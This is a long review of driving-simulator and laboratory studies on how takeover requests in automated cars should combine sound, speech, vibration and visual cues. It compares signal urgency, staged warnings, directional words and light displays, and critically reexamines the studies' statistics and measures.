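Politis's ninth experiment is a better test of an added visual signal. Twenty-one people played a card-matching game on a tablet beside the driving screen. About every half-minute, they received one of three messages as speech, as text on the driving screen, as a vibration on the wrist that copied the rhythm of the speech, or as some combination of these. They had to brake if the message was about an imminent collision, or press a button on the steering wheel to take over if it was about a weak GPS signal or a road toll.

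In the table, speech alone and speech with text differ by about five responses out of 126. Drivers were not significantly faster with the text either, and they kept to their lane about equally well. Politis's analysis again treated each person's repeated responses as independent, which overstated the certainty, but it still showed no benefit from the text.

Drivers did very badly with text alone. Their first response was correct only 40 percent of the time, and in the collision scenario they failed to respond in 15 of 42 trials. Their average response time was 6.9 seconds, counting each missed message as ten seconds. If Politis had not tested speech alone, the experiment would have looked like strong evidence for combining speech with text.

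In his tenth experiment, 20 people played the same game with sound effects added, and every takeover request followed an automation failure as the car in front braked. The warning sounds were beeps or speech. With sound alone, drivers failed to brake only once in 152 trials, so there were almost no failures for a visual signal to prevent. Drivers were also no faster with the visual signal.

Huang and colleagues found a clear gain from adding a visual signal to a voice warning. Participants wore a virtual-reality headset for a ten-minute drive with 12 sudden hazards, including animals, pedestrians and landslides. One group had no warning, another heard a voice say "warning", a third saw a red triangle on the windscreen and a red outline around the hazard, and a fourth got both signals. Among the 157 people whose data they analysed, those with both signals reacted faster than those with the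 voice alone, and about as fast as those with only the visual signal.

The procedure included no side task, however, and the triangle appeared directly in front of the driver's head. A driver looking down at a phone would not see it so easily. Unlike the voice, the visual signal also showed which object was dangerous, so the gain may have come from this extra information instead of the extra sense. A further weakness is that the researchers compared reaction times with tests meant for repeated measurements of the same people, although each group contained different people.

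The half-second gain in Salminen and colleagues' experiment is harder to interpret. Twelve people played a game on a phone and pressed a button on the steering wheel when they had taken over. The combined signal always came in the last block, after they had already taken over 12 times, so practice alone could explain the gain. The researchers also did not statistically compare the combined signal with the single ones. When a beep confirmed each takeover, the gain was only about 0.2 seconds.

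### When extra signals slow drivers down

*Take-over again* describes several earlier experiments on driver assistance in which extra signals made responses slower. In a 2006 simulator study, John Lee and colleagues warned drivers that their adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, had reached its limits. Drivers braked 400 milliseconds later when the warning added a vibrating seat and a pulse of the brakes to the visual signal and sound. At 120 km/h, a car travels 13 metres in that time.

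This result is evidence against adding a third and fourth signal, but it doesn't show that sound works better alone, or which of the two additions did the harm. For example, a brake pulse could have made drivers think the car was already dealing with the problem.

In a more relevant comparison, Lees and colleagues found in 2012 that drivers in a simulator responded more slowly to a sound with a visual cue than to the sound alone. The drivers were steering manually, so they were presumably already watching the road. The visual cue could have drawn their eyes away from it, whereas a driver looking at a phone during automated driving has to look up anyway.

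In Politis's ninth experiment, drivers responded correctly 98 percent of the time to speech and text, but 93 percent of the time when the wrist vibration was added. The difference was significant, though the way the analysis counted responses may partly explain it.

Laboratory experiments are more favourable to adding a second signal. Petermeijer and colleagues cite work by Adele Diederich and Hans Colonius in which people responded faster to a light, a tone and a vibration together than to any two of them, and faster to two than to one. They also cite a combined analysis of 43 studies of people working with machines, which found that people responded faster when a visual signal came with a sound or a vibration. But that analysis compared the pairs with the visual signal alone, so, like the trial by Naujoks and colleagues, it does not show whether adding a visual signal to a sound helps.

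### A takeover request without sound

Some drivers can't hear a takeover sound, and others may miss it because their music is too loud. In *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss*, Chu, Lo and Huang (2026) tested requests that used only visual cues and vibration. None of their 40 participants reported hearing loss. Half wore earplugs under headphones that played white noise, and the other half could hear normally.

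The simulated car travelled at 60 mph in the middle of three lanes. Roadworks blocked that lane six times in each of three drives, and the car in front stopped. The driver had to brake, check the vehicles behind in the neighbouring lanes and steer into the safer one. Until the takeover request came, the driver picked the odd one out of four options on a screen and said the answer aloud.

The researchers compared three kinds of message. A plain alert was a red circle, a vibration across the middle of the seat, or both. An instruction used an arrow or a directional vibration to show which way to steer. An informative message indicated the side on which another car was approaching from behind.

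Drivers first touched the controls after an average of 1.38 seconds when they got a visual signal and vibration together, 1.61 seconds with the visual signal alone and 1.65 seconds with vibration alone. They began to steer round the obstacle after 2.13, 2.50 and 2.55 seconds respectively. So a second signal can speed up a takeover even when neither signal is a sound, but these averages don't show whether drivers combined the two signals or one stood in for the other.

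Drivers reacted fastest to plain alerts, in 1.45 seconds on average, compared with 1.61 for instructions and 1.58 for information. When both senses were involved, however, plain alerts also led to the most abrupt manoeuvres. The table shows the average peak acceleration, which includes braking and swerving, when drivers both saw and felt the request:

| Message | Peak acceleration |
|---|---|
| Plain alert | 9.08 m/s² |
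| Instruction | 8.12 m/s² |
| Information about the other car | 7.60 m/s² |

Even the gentlest of these manoeuvres involved hard braking or steering, probably in part because the researchers had told drivers to respond promptly and to brake first. With plain alerts, manoeuvres were gentler, at about 8.1 m/s², when either the visual signal or the vibration came alone. Adding the second signal therefore saved time but made the takeover rougher.

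Drivers took 2.94 seconds to begin steering when the instruction came through vibration alone, significantly longer than with an arrow. They had learned the vibration patterns in a short training session and may have needed time to interpret them.

The simulated hearing loss made no significant difference to any measure, which is unsurprising because no takeover request used sound. Chu and colleagues point out that 20 people in each group is too few to rule out small differences. They did not report how much sound the earplugs and headphones blocked.

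People who have been deaf for years may rely more on looking around than people who wear earplugs temporarily. They might notice a light sooner, or be hindered more by a side task that occupies their eyes. Chu and colleagues recommend testing drivers who have hearing loss.

The experiment also can't show how much a visual signal or a vibration would make up for a missed beep, because nobody received a beep.

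### Why the results differ

Visual signals combined with vibrations worked well in the study by Chu and colleagues but badly in the one by Wang and colleagues, where drivers failed to take over safely in 8 of 28 attempts. One likely reason is that the side tasks differed. Wang's drivers watched a television series on a phone and may have been too absorbed to notice a message on the dashboard. Chu's drivers did an odd-one-out task, which takes less attention and kept their eyes on a screen.

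The position of the visual signal also matters. Drivers in Politis's study often missed text on the driving screen while playing on a tablet. Salminen and colleagues reflected a row of lights in the windscreen, and only one driver had trouble noticing it, once, while playing on a phone.

The trials also used beeps of different loudness. The beeps measured 105 decibels in *Take-over again*, though the researchers measured this with a phone app, and about 81 decibels in the experiment with 101 drivers. Salminen and colleagues used beeps of 68 decibels against simulated engine noise of up to 60. Their drivers responded more slowly on average to beeps than to lights or vibration, but the differences were not significant. Hardly anyone could miss a beep at 105 decibels, so a second signal had little to add, but it could help more when the sound is quiet.

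A second signal may also help less if it doesn't match the first. Petermeijer and colleagues suggest that signals with different meanings, timing or locations can seem like a series of separate warnings. The beeps and vibrations in *Take-over again* had the same rhythm and came from the same side, so they should have seemed like one warning. Lee and colleagues combined four signals, which drivers may have found harder to treat as one request.

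The instructions drivers receive beforehand may matter even more. The drivers in *Take-over again* knew they had to take the wheel with both hands and avoid an obstacle. They then met the same obstacle 18 times, roughly every two minutes, and got faster with practice. Wang and colleagues told their drivers to grip the wheel and brake. One signal will usually be enough for a person who expects a request at any moment and knows what to do.

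These experiments may therefore underestimate how useful a second signal would be on the road, where requests are rarer. But a driver who rarely gets a request may find two unfamiliar signals more confusing than one.

These explanations would be easier to separate if researchers described their signals fully. Jansen, Tinga and colleagues (2022), in *Devil in the details*, reviewed 391 takeover requests from 189 studies and found no standard design. On average, the studies reported only about half the details that the reviewers looked for. Earlier meta-analyses accounted for which senses a request used but not for how it was designed, so they treated a 68-decibel beep and a 105-decibel beep as the same.

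Wang and colleagues give the rate of their seat vibration as 600 times a minute (10 hertz) in one place and as 200 hertz in another. The figures may describe two different properties of the vibration, but Wang and colleagues don't explain how they are related, so readers can't be sure what drivers felt.

### Noticing or understanding

A second signal that helps drivers understand the situation should let them choose a manoeuvre more quickly or more accurately once they have looked up. If it only helps them notice the request, they should start responding sooner but then take about as long as drivers who hear only the sound.

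The times in *Take-over again* fit the second pattern better. On average, drivers who got both beeps and vibration began turning the wheel 0.16 seconds sooner than those who got only beeps, and completed the lane change 0.26 seconds sooner. They seem to have kept a small head start without gaining much more time afterwards. The combination's lead over vibration alone also stayed at about a quarter of a second throughout the manoeuvre. The researchers describe the effect as fading because this lead was statistically significant only at the start, but drivers' times varied more later on, which made the same gap harder to detect.

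The experiment with 101 drivers shows something similar for single signals. Drivers moved the wheel 0.75 seconds later after the lights than after the beeps, and made their first deliberate turn 0.64 seconds later. The beeps seem to have prompted drivers to start sooner, with little effect on how long they took to decide.

When Wang and colleagues gave drivers all three signals together, the drivers reacted after 0.99 seconds on average. The voice spoke three Chinese characters a second and could not have finished the request by then, so the drivers can hardly have been responding to its meaning. With any combination that included the voice, drivers then took about two seconds to grip the wheel and brake.

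In Chu and colleagues' experiment, drivers who got both signals first touched the controls 0.23 seconds sooner than those who got only the visual signal, and their lead grew to 0.38 seconds by the time they began to steer. But drivers with both signals also began steering sooner when the alerts were plain and contained no information about the lanes. The second signal couldn't have helped them choose a lane in that case, so it probably made the request more noticeable or more urgent.

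Politis's ninth experiment comes closest to testing comprehension, because drivers had to brake for one message and press a button for the other two. Most did this correctly with speech alone, but they already knew all three messages from an earlier experiment in the same session. Drivers gave a few more correct responses when text was added. Politis counted both missed messages and wrong responses as errors, so these extra correct responses could have come from drivers who would otherwise have missed the message rather than misunderstood it.

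A visual signal may improve understanding if it adds information that the sound lacks. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the red outline marked the object to avoid, but drivers who heard only the voice looked at the hazard for about as long as those who also saw the outline, and the two groups' estimated chances of avoiding it differed by less than the margin of error. Drivers may have recognised an animal or a landslide without the outline once they were watching the road.

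The smoother manoeuvres after informative messages in Chu and colleagues' experiment are more promising. Drivers who knew that a car was approaching on the left may have planned a move to the right before turning the wheel. But the researchers measured only times and accelerations, not whether drivers chose the safer lane. The drivers may have understood the traffic better, or acted more gently because a picture of two cars seemed less alarming than a red circle.

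## Simulator trials: changing the urgency, wording or direction of the sound

Of the alerts Chu and colleagues tested, the plain ones got the quickest reactions. They also led to the roughest manoeuvres when drivers both saw and felt them. A more urgent sound could have the same effect: drivers might reach for the controls sooner but then brake too hard or steer towards an occupied lane. Researchers who measured only reaction time would miss these errors and judge the warning a success.

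### More urgent sounds

Politis tested the effect of urgency on braking in his third experiment. Fifteen people steered a simulated car at about 80 mph behind another car. Sometimes the car in front braked just as a warning came, sometimes it braked without a warning, and sometimes the warning came alone. Participants had to brake in all three cases. The warnings were the 21 signals from the rating experiment, and Politis told participants only that the signals were meant to vary in urgency.

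Drivers braked soonest when the car in front braked and they received a warning at the same time. They also braked sooner after high-urgency warnings than after medium-urgency ones, a fairly large effect (*r* = 0.53). The difference between medium and low urgency was not quite significant. These results combine sounds, lights and vibrations, so they don't show how much urgency matters for sound alone.

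More urgent warnings did little to improve driving. Urgency did not affect how far the car strayed within its lane. When the car in front braked, drivers steered more steadily after medium-urgency warnings than after low-urgency ones, but high urgency brought no further improvement. Drivers steered less steadily when a warning accompanied the braking than when there was no warning. Politis suggests that the combination startled them, and some participants said it did.

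The experiment also partly tests urgency mapping, because the situation was urgent only when the car in front really braked. If matching the warning's urgency to the situation mattered, high-urgency warnings should have had a larger advantage in those trials. Politis reports no general pattern of this kind. However, the main benefit of a mild warning in a mild situation is that the driver can take more time, and participants had to brake as soon as they could in every trial.

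NHTSA ran two simulator experiments on the five characteristics that its earlier work had linked to urgency, measuring both collisions and reactions. In the first, 174 people, mostly young, followed a car at 50 mph while judging which way striped patterns on roadside billboards leaned. After several minutes, the car in front slowed abruptly to 10 mph. Each person heard one of seven warnings or none, and nobody had told them that their car had a collision warning.

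One warning met all five criteria for an urgent sound, with a pitch of 1,576 hertz and pulses of 200 milliseconds. The other six failed the criterion for pulse length because their pulses were twice as long, and five of them also failed one other criterion. Two of those five failed on pitch, at 700 and 3,000 hertz.

Drivers who heard the warning that met all five criteria took 0.68 seconds on average to lift their foot from the accelerator, compared with 0.97 seconds for the low-pitched warning and 1.03 for the high-pitched one. All three groups were significantly faster than drivers without a warning, but the differences between the warnings were not significant. Among drivers who heard a warning, collision rates were highest in the two groups whose warning was too low or too high in pitch.

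This is an example of a fast reaction that didn't lead to a good outcome, but the statistical evidence is weak. Collisions did not differ significantly across the eight original groups, which had about 22 people each. After seeing the results, the researchers merged some groups and then found that drivers who heard the wrong pitch crashed significantly more often than those who heard the best warning. Even the best warning did not significantly reduce collisions compared with no warning.

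The difference may be partly due to what people thought the sound meant. Afterwards, 71 percent of those who heard the best warning said it was a collision warning, compared with 42 percent of those who heard one with the wrong pitch. Other people thought that the experiment was over or that they had made a mistake in the billboard task. A driver who thinks the sound is about the billboards may react by lifting a foot from the accelerator but not go on to brake. The comparison is between groups, though, so it doesn't show that the people who misunderstood the sound were the ones who crashed.

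In the second experiment, 101 students in a moving simulator compared numbers on a touchscreen while driving at 65 mph. The car ahead suddenly changed lanes and revealed a much slower vehicle. Drivers heard the best warning from the first experiment, the high-pitched one, or nothing.

At this first encounter, the best warning made people brake about 0.35 seconds sooner than no warning, a borderline significant difference. It didn't significantly change how many people crashed, but those who crashed were travelling at 31 mph on average, compared with 45 mph after no warning. Speed at impact after the high-pitched warning did not differ significantly from speed after the best warning or no warning. Video of the drivers' faces also showed only a small difference between the two sounds. After the best warning, 12 of 30 people looked straight at the road without seeming confused, compared with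 10 of 32 after the high-pitched one.

In the third drive, drivers faced the same hazard again. Of those who had always heard the best warning, 20 percent crashed, compared with more than 40 percent of those who had never heard a warning. Drivers who had always heard the high-pitched warning crashed slightly more often than in their first drive. None of the differences in crash rates was significant, and some data were missing because of simulator sickness and equipment faults.

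The two experiments suggest that a well-designed urgent sound can make a crash less severe by getting drivers to brake sooner. But all the drivers were already steering, with a foot near the pedals, and braking was nearly always a sensible response. An urgent sound could do less good, and perhaps some harm, when a driver using a phone needs only to hold the wheel and keep going.

### Warning in stages

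A takeover request can be staged, starting with a mild signal and becoming more urgent as time runs out. The early signal gives the driver time to put down a phone and look around before having to act.

*Optimal Time Intervals in Two-Stage Takeover Warning Systems* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) tested how long the gap between the two warnings should be. Thirty-two young drivers played Tetris on a phone while a simulated car drove at 100 km/h in the middle of three lanes. A voice said "attention please" and then, 3, 5, 7 or 9 seconds later, "take over please". The second message always came seven seconds before the car would reach an obstacle that blocked two of the lanes. Each driver experienced all four gaps.

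Zhang and colleagues measured when drivers put a hand on the wheel from the first message, but measured takeover time from the second. The fourth column of this table adds the gap to the takeover time, to show how long the whole process took:

| Gap between messages | Hand on wheel, after first message | Takeover, after second message | Takeover, after first message | Peak acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
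| 3 s | 3.3 s | 1.5 s | 4.5 s | 1.5 m/s² |
| 5 s | 3.6 s | 1.2 s | 6.2 s | 1.6 m/s² |
| 7 s | 4.4 s | 1.3 s | 8.3 s | 1.5 m/s² |
| 9 s | 5.4 s | 1.5 s | 10.5 s | 1.6 m/s² |

The average driver was already holding the wheel when the second message came after a gap of five seconds or more, but not after a gap of three seconds. This probably explains much of why drivers took over sooner after a five-second gap than after a three-second one.

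It can't explain why the drivers were slower again after nine seconds. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the drivers' attention had drifted by then. The three people with the best combined scores for takeovers and Tetris won money, so some drivers may have gone back to the game.

Drivers also rated their awareness of the situation higher after a five-second gap than after a three-second one. Those who had scored high on a questionnaire about anxiety and worry gave especially low ratings after the shortest gap. Drivers gave these ratings after the takeover, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings may partly reflect how well it had gone.

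The gap did not significantly affect peak acceleration. All the manoeuvres were gentle, since there was no other traffic and drivers still had seven seconds after the second message. Sanghavi, Jeon and colleagues reported a compatible result in *Multimodal Takeover Request Displays for Semi-Automated Vehicles*, which varied the time budget of a single-stage request. Drivers braked hardest with three seconds and less hard with five or seven, but increasing the budget from seven seconds to nine made no significant difference. Extra warning time may therefore do little to make takeovers smoother once drivers have about seven seconds, at least on a simple road.

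Zhang and colleagues describe two earlier experiments that included a request without a first stage, which their own study did not test. In one, two-stage requests led to better takeovers, better situation awareness and less stress than single ones. In the other, asking drivers to watch the road before a possible takeover request shortened their takeover time and kept them further from a collision. Part of these benefits may come from hearing a signal earlier, whether or not it is mild. Comparing a mild first signal with an urgent one given at the same moment could test this.

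In *Driver compliance to take-over requests with different auditory outputs in conditional automation*, Forster, Naujoks and colleagues tested a takeover warning with three stages over 20 seconds. Seventeen people read a magazine while a simulated car drove at 130 km/h towards a place where yellow lane markings appeared beside the white ones. A head-up display first showed a message about the problem. Seven seconds later it showed a request to take over, with a countdown, and after another seven seconds it showed an urgent request, accompanied by three beeps.

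Each driver did the trial twice, with different sounds at the first stage. Only three people in each condition waited for the urgent stage before putting a hand on the wheel. Most had time to put the magazine away, and nobody had an accident. One driver never switched the automation off, but went through the new markings with both hands on the wheel.

A staged request works only if the car gets information about the problem early enough. At 130 km/h, the car covers 722 metres in 20 seconds, which is much further than the driver in the blocked-lane example has. Forster and colleagues assume that the car will get information about problems ahead from other vehicles. A staged request is easiest to provide for a motorway exit or planned roadworks, and hardest for a crash hidden behind the vehicle in front, where the car may have no time for a mild signal.

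### Tones and phrases

Forster and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether adding speech to a tone improves it. In one drive, the first stage began with two beeps. In the other, a woman's voice also said, in German, "Unclear lane ahead, please take over soon", which took 3.5 seconds. The head-up display was the same in both drives, and nobody had explained it or the sounds beforehand.

| Driver's action | Beeps | Beeps and speech | Significant? |
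|---|---|---|---|
| First look at the road | 1.29 s | 1.42 s | No |
| At least one hand on the wheel | 7.84 s | 5.66 s | Yes |
| Both hands free of the magazine | 9.12 s | 6.13 s | Yes |
| Automation switched off | 9.86 s | 8.26 s | No |

Drivers looked up equally soon with or without the voice, presumably because they heard the beeps in both drives. The voice made a difference only afterwards, when they had to work out what the beeps meant. The added speech here seems to have helped drivers interpret a request, whereas the added signals in *Take-over again* seemed to help them notice one.

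The timing of the takeover request may explain the difference. The request didn't appear on the display until seven seconds after the beeps, while the voice message included it within the first few seconds. Drivers who heard only beeps put a hand on the wheel after 7.84 seconds on average, just after the request appeared. They may have understood the announcement but seen no reason to act yet.

The order of the drives also affected the results. People who heard only beeps in their first drive were much faster in the second, when they heard speech. Those who started with speech were about as fast in their second drive, with beeps alone. Forster and colleagues suggest that this group had already learned what the display meant.

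This pattern could appear even if speech helped both groups. If speech saves two seconds and practice saves another two, people who start with beeps will be four seconds faster in their second drive, while those who start with speech will show no change, because practice makes up for losing the voice. Averaging over both orders still gives a fair estimate of the effect of speech, unless hearing the phrase once also makes the later beeps easier to understand. With 17 drivers and one takeover in each condition, the experiment is too small to show which happened.

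Sixteen of the 17 drivers preferred the voice, and the drivers rated the system's usability at 92 out of 100 with speech and 74 without. The one who preferred beeps thought speech could become annoying if it came too often. None of this shows that the takeovers were better. Drivers only had to follow a lane, and putting a hand on the wheel two seconds sooner adds little safety when 12 seconds remain.

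It would matter more with a seven-second time budget, but the phrase would then take up half of that time. Drivers seem to wait for the end of a phrase only if they need to. In two of Politis's experiments, they needed only the first word.

His seventh experiment used the same 20 people as his identification test of beeps and words. This time they had to brake for the most urgent warnings, such as "Danger! Collision imminent", and ignore the others. The car in front always braked when an urgent warning sounded.

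People braked about equally fast for abstract and language-based warnings. They braked by mistake for a milder warning only once in 1,120 trials. This shows that people can learn to respond only to urgent warnings, whether or not the warnings use words. But the participants had just spent a session learning the warnings, and the brake lights ahead gave them another clue.

Politis also found a trend towards better lane-keeping with the language-based warnings, which narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.053), and suggests that speech may startle drivers less than beeps. This explanation is doubtful because the average included lane-keeping before each warning as well as after it. The warnings came in random order, so the type of warning couldn't have affected how people steered before they heard it.

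In his tenth experiment, the automation failed as the car in front braked. The results seem at first to favour beeps. Drivers braked after an average of 1.11 seconds with abstract warnings and 1.42 seconds with language-based ones, which said or spelled out "Danger! Collision imminent. You have control!" They also strayed further from the middle of the lane after the language-based warnings (1.23 metres, compared with 0.94).

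But these averages combine sound, vibration and visual warnings, and the visual ones accounted for much of the difference. As in his ninth experiment, drivers often responded late to text on the driving screen, whereas a flashing red circle was easier to notice. The experiment therefore provides better evidence about text warnings than about spoken ones.

It does show that drivers don't need to wait for a phrase to end. The spoken message lasted 2.7 seconds, but on average drivers responded to the language-based warnings well before that, even counting the slow responses to text. Braking was always the right response, and "Danger" was enough to prompt it. The driver in the blocked-lane example may have to choose between braking and changing lanes, and would need to hear more.

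Putting the instruction first could reduce this delay. "Stopped car ahead, take over" leaves the instruction until the end, as did the phrase Forster and colleagues used. "Take over, stopped car ahead" would let the driver start moving while still hearing the reason. This idea is plausible, but none of these experiments tested it directly by comparing the same words in a different order.

### Sounds that point to a lane

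A sound can indicate a direction through a single word or by coming from one side. Sanghavi and colleagues tested the second method with a simple tone. Twenty-four people played a number puzzle while a simulated car drove at 110 km/h in the middle of three lanes. An obstacle then blocked that lane and one of the others. The tone came from the side with the free lane for half the participants and from straight ahead for the rest. Everyone also saw text and an icon on the dashboard.

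The table gives the average time until drivers first braked or steered:

| Time budget | Tone from straight ahead | Tone from the free side |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.30 s | 1.23 s |
| 5 s | 2.01 s | 1.60 s |
| 7 s | 2.17 s | 2.35 s |
| 9 s | 2.43 s | 2.25 s |

Overall, drivers reacted 0.12 seconds sooner to the directional tone, but they reacted later to it when they had seven seconds to take over. The overall difference was statistically significant, but the analysis treated each driver's 12 takeovers as independent, which overstated the certainty. Drivers who heard the directional tone drove slightly more slowly during the takeover but braked no more gently, and they did not rate the sound significantly better.

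Fog limited the view to about 100 metres, which the car covers in 3.3 seconds at 110 km/h. Drivers with a longer time budget who looked up straight away couldn't yet see which lane was free, so one might expect a clue from the tone to have helped more than it did.

The choice of measure may have hidden some of the directional sound's value. In 68 percent of takeovers, the driver braked first, which doesn't require knowing which lane is free. A better test of a directional sound is whether the driver's first steering movement is toward the free lane.

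Arabian and colleagues measured this with words instead of tones. Their 48 participants, aged 24 to 69, wore headphones in a simulator with Level 2 automation. The car travelled at 60 mph in the middle of three lanes. After four seconds, all the screens and mirrors went grey for at least another four. When the road reappeared, the automation switched off. A stationary vehicle was three seconds ahead in the middle lane and a truck blocked one of the side lanes, so the driver had to steer into the other.

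A voice said "Left", "Right" or "Look" for 400 milliseconds, starting either as the road reappeared or 200, 400 or 600 milliseconds earlier. "Left" came through the left headphone only, "Right" through the right one, and "Look" through both. The directional words named the side with the free lane in one drive and the side with the truck in the other. Both drives included "Look" for comparison. The researchers explained the rule and gave 12 practice trials before each drive.

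| Warning | First steering, after the road reappeared | First steered the right way | Peak sideways acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word naming the free side | 0.51 s | 94% | 3.6 m/s² |
| Word naming the truck's side | 0.55 s | 95% | 3.7 m/s² |
| "Look" | 0.93 s | 86% | 4.3 m/s² |

With either kind of directional word, drivers steered about 0.4 seconds sooner than with "Look", made fewer than half as many wrong first turns and swerved less sharply. So a more informative sound can make a takeover both faster and better. This is probably because the word gave drivers some of the information they needed to choose a response, whereas an urgent beep only signals that they should respond quickly. Arabian and colleagues suggest that starting earlier also left more time for a smooth manoeuvre.

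Drivers were only 0.04 seconds faster when the warning named the free side than when it named the truck's side. They also rated their workload lower, at 7.4 out of 20 compared with 8.3. Sideways acceleration did not differ significantly.

Earlier studies disagree about whether warnings should point towards the hazard. Arabian and colleagues cite a video-based experiment in which people responded faster to warnings that did, and an experiment by de Winter and others that found no difference. The second experiment also found no effect of direction on how often people steered the correct way. Using one rule consistently, and making sure drivers know it, probably matters more than which rule the designer chooses.

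The conditions strongly favoured directional words. The words were always right, and drivers used only one rule at a time. They had their hands on the wheel and no other task, and they made the same basic manoeuvre 48 times. A driver who hears "Left" for the first time in months might hesitate over which rule applies, and that could use up the 0.4 seconds.

The word always matched the side it came from, so the experiment can't separate their effects either. The small benefit of Sanghavi and colleagues' tone suggests that the word accounted for most of the effect, but the two experiments differed in too many ways for a firm comparison.

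### Counting from the sound

Drivers seem to respond faster when a sound comes before what they see. For each extra 224 milliseconds between hearing the word and seeing the road, the time to first steering fell by 25 percent for words naming the free side, 22 percent for words naming the truck's side and 6 percent for "Look". Arabian and colleagues attribute this to weaker visual dominance and therefore advise delaying a visual cue that accompanies a directional sound.

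However, they counted time from the moment the road reappeared. A driver who heard "Left" 600 milliseconds earlier had already had that time to understand the word and prepare to steer. This head start should make drivers steer sooner after the road reappears, whether or not vision dominates hearing.

The published averages and percentages are enough to estimate when drivers steered after the sound. The average delay was 300 milliseconds, so the time to first steering after the road reappeared, with a delay of *d* milliseconds, is roughly:

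T(d) = average time × (1 − reduction)^((d − 300) ÷ 224)

For words naming the free side, the average is 0.51 seconds and the reduction is 0.25. This gives about 0.75 seconds with no delay and 0.35 with a delay of 600 milliseconds. Adding the delay back gives the time from the start of the sound:

| Warning | No delay: after sound and road together | 600 ms delay: after the road | 600 ms delay: after the sound |
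|---|---|---|---|
| Word naming the free side | 0.75 s | 0.35 s | 0.95 s |
| Word naming the truck's side | 0.77 s | 0.39 s | 0.99 s |
| "Look" | 1.02 s | 0.85 s | 1.45 s |

When the view of the road was delayed, drivers steered later, measured from the sound. The difference was about 0.2 seconds for the directional words and 0.4 seconds for "Look". At 60 mph, a car travels more than five metres in 0.2 seconds. These results give designers no reason to delay a visual cue that could start at the same time as the sound.

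The directional words still have an advantage after the recalculation, because all three kinds of warning came with the same delays. With the sound's 0.6-second head start, drivers steered about 0.4 seconds earlier when they heard a direction, but less than 0.2 seconds earlier when they heard "Look". Hearing a direction let them decide which way to go before seeing the road, whereas "Look" could only make them more alert.

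Drivers' first turns were also slightly more accurate with longer delays, so the extra speed did not come with more mistakes. This improvement did not differ significantly between the three kinds of warning. The sound should therefore come as early as the car can provide it, but this does not mean that the visual cue should be delayed.

The experiment can't show whether drivers would have steered on the word alone, because the automation stayed on until the road reappeared and they could not take over before then. They may have been ready to steer earlier, or they may have wanted to check the lane first.

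The delayed visual information was also the road, not an icon or a light. Drivers need to see the road to steer safely, whereas an icon may only repeat what the sound conveyed. Delaying an icon while the road stays in view could have a different effect, or none. To test this, an experiment would have to keep the road visible, vary only when the icon appears, and time the response from the sound.

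A Level 3 driver who is looking at a phone already gets a delay of this kind. In Forster and colleagues' study, drivers first looked at the road about 1.3 to 1.4 seconds after the request began, almost a second after a 400-millisecond word would have ended. A single word such as "Left" could therefore give drivers a direction before they look at the road, without the system adding a delay. But the drivers in Arabian and colleagues' study were waiting for the word with nothing else to do, and someone absorbed in a message might hear a voice without catching the direction.

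## Visual and peripheral cues: what they show and where they appear

A visual cue can supply information that a series of beeps doesn't, and it can stay lit until the driver looks up. If a stationary car is blocking the driver's lane, a picture of a stationary car would show what the warning is about, a frame around the real car would show where it is, a shrinking bar would show how much time is left, and an arrow towards the free lane would suggest what to do.

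A visual cue helps only if the driver sees it while looking at a phone. Ambient vision can pick up a flash, but icons and text need focal vision, so a busy driver who doesn't look up will get less from a more detailed cue. A designer can use a sound to make the driver look up and put the visual cue where the driver is likely to look, or put the cue on the screen the driver is already using. Colley, Gruler and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles*, cite a test of the second approach by Thomas Köhn and others, who interrupted people's tasks every 30 seconds to show them the road ahead on the screen. People reacted sooner to takeover requests and rated their own awareness higher, but the interruptions increased their mental load.

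Few experiments measured how a visual cue affects perceived urgency, understanding of the scene and the takeover itself. Researchers have also compared only a few visual designs with the same sound without a visual cue. These designs include a growing disk, a box drawn around a pedestrian, visual explanations added to music, and an explanation on the steering wheel.

### Icons, reasons and countdowns

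Most takeover designs use the dashboard. Colley and colleagues reviewed 32 papers and found 22 designs for the instrument cluster, ten that used augmented reality, which overlays graphics on the view of the road, and two that used an ordinary head-up display. About a third of the designs showed only an instruction to take over, and another third added the reason. Only eight gave details such as distances or the positions of other vehicles.

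Even a short explanation can slow drivers down. In an experiment by Marcel Walch and others, which Colley and colleagues describe, adding the alert "Fog" made takeovers slower but drivers more comfortable. Park, Ji and Kang (2023), in *Effect of a looming visual cue on situation awareness and perceived urgency*, cite an experiment in which people reacted more slowly to a sound with a visual explanation on the steering wheel than to the sound alone. They attribute the delay to the time needed to process the explanation. A slower reaction could still lead to a better manoeuvre, but the delay isn't worth it when the driver has only seven seconds.

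Time left seems well suited to a visual display, because a driver can check it at any moment. In *Sound and vision*, Ponnambalam, de Zwart and Jansen (2023) tested such a display online with 196 people. Participants watched videos filmed from the driver's seat of a simulated car while counting how often a 4 appeared on a phone in the picture. Smiley faces on the dashboard showed the current and upcoming levels of automation, and a bar of light across the dashboard shrank as the change in level approached. The videos had either no sound or one of three sets of sounds, which played 60, 30 and 10 seconds before the change.

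Many people did not understand the display before it was explained, and adding sound did not reliably help. Without sound, 53 percent picked the correct meaning from four options. With sound, 35 to 60 percent did, depending on the set of sounds, but no two versions differed significantly.

Ponnambalam and colleagues also asked people to estimate the time remaining when 25 seconds were left, and again when 5 were left. With the bar alone, the second estimate was lower than the first only 56 percent of the time, and random guessing would have achieved this nearly half the time. People busy with the phone evidently learned little from the bar, even though it was in plain view. The figure rose to 68 percent with the most elaborate sounds, a significant improvement, but these sounds did not make people accurate. Among those who realised that time was running out, the two estimates differed by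 11 seconds on average, when the true difference was 20. The experiment tested only understanding, since nobody had to take over.

### Light at the edge of vision

A light strip can indicate a side by which part of it lights up, and urgency by how it flashes.

*Assisting drivers with ambient take-over requests in highly automated driving* (Sadeghian Borojeni, Chuang and colleagues, 2016) describes a driving-simulator test of light displays aimed at drivers' peripheral vision. Lights that conveyed information about the context led to shorter reaction times and longer times to collision, without adding to drivers' workload. Whether the light pattern moved or stayed still made no difference to the takeover. Because the benefit came from the information in the light, the study doesn't show whether adding a plain light to a beep would help.

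The position of the light may matter little, as long as it stays near the driver's view of the road. *Evaluation of ambient light displays for requests to intervene* compared a strip at the base of the windscreen with one on the steering wheel. Forty drivers experienced two takeover requests and two events in which the car made itself safe without their help. They generally reacted correctly with both strips, and there was no significant difference in how they took over or where they looked. They also rated both strips positively, unlike the people who judged a light strip from a drawing in the survey by Bazilinskyy and colleagues.

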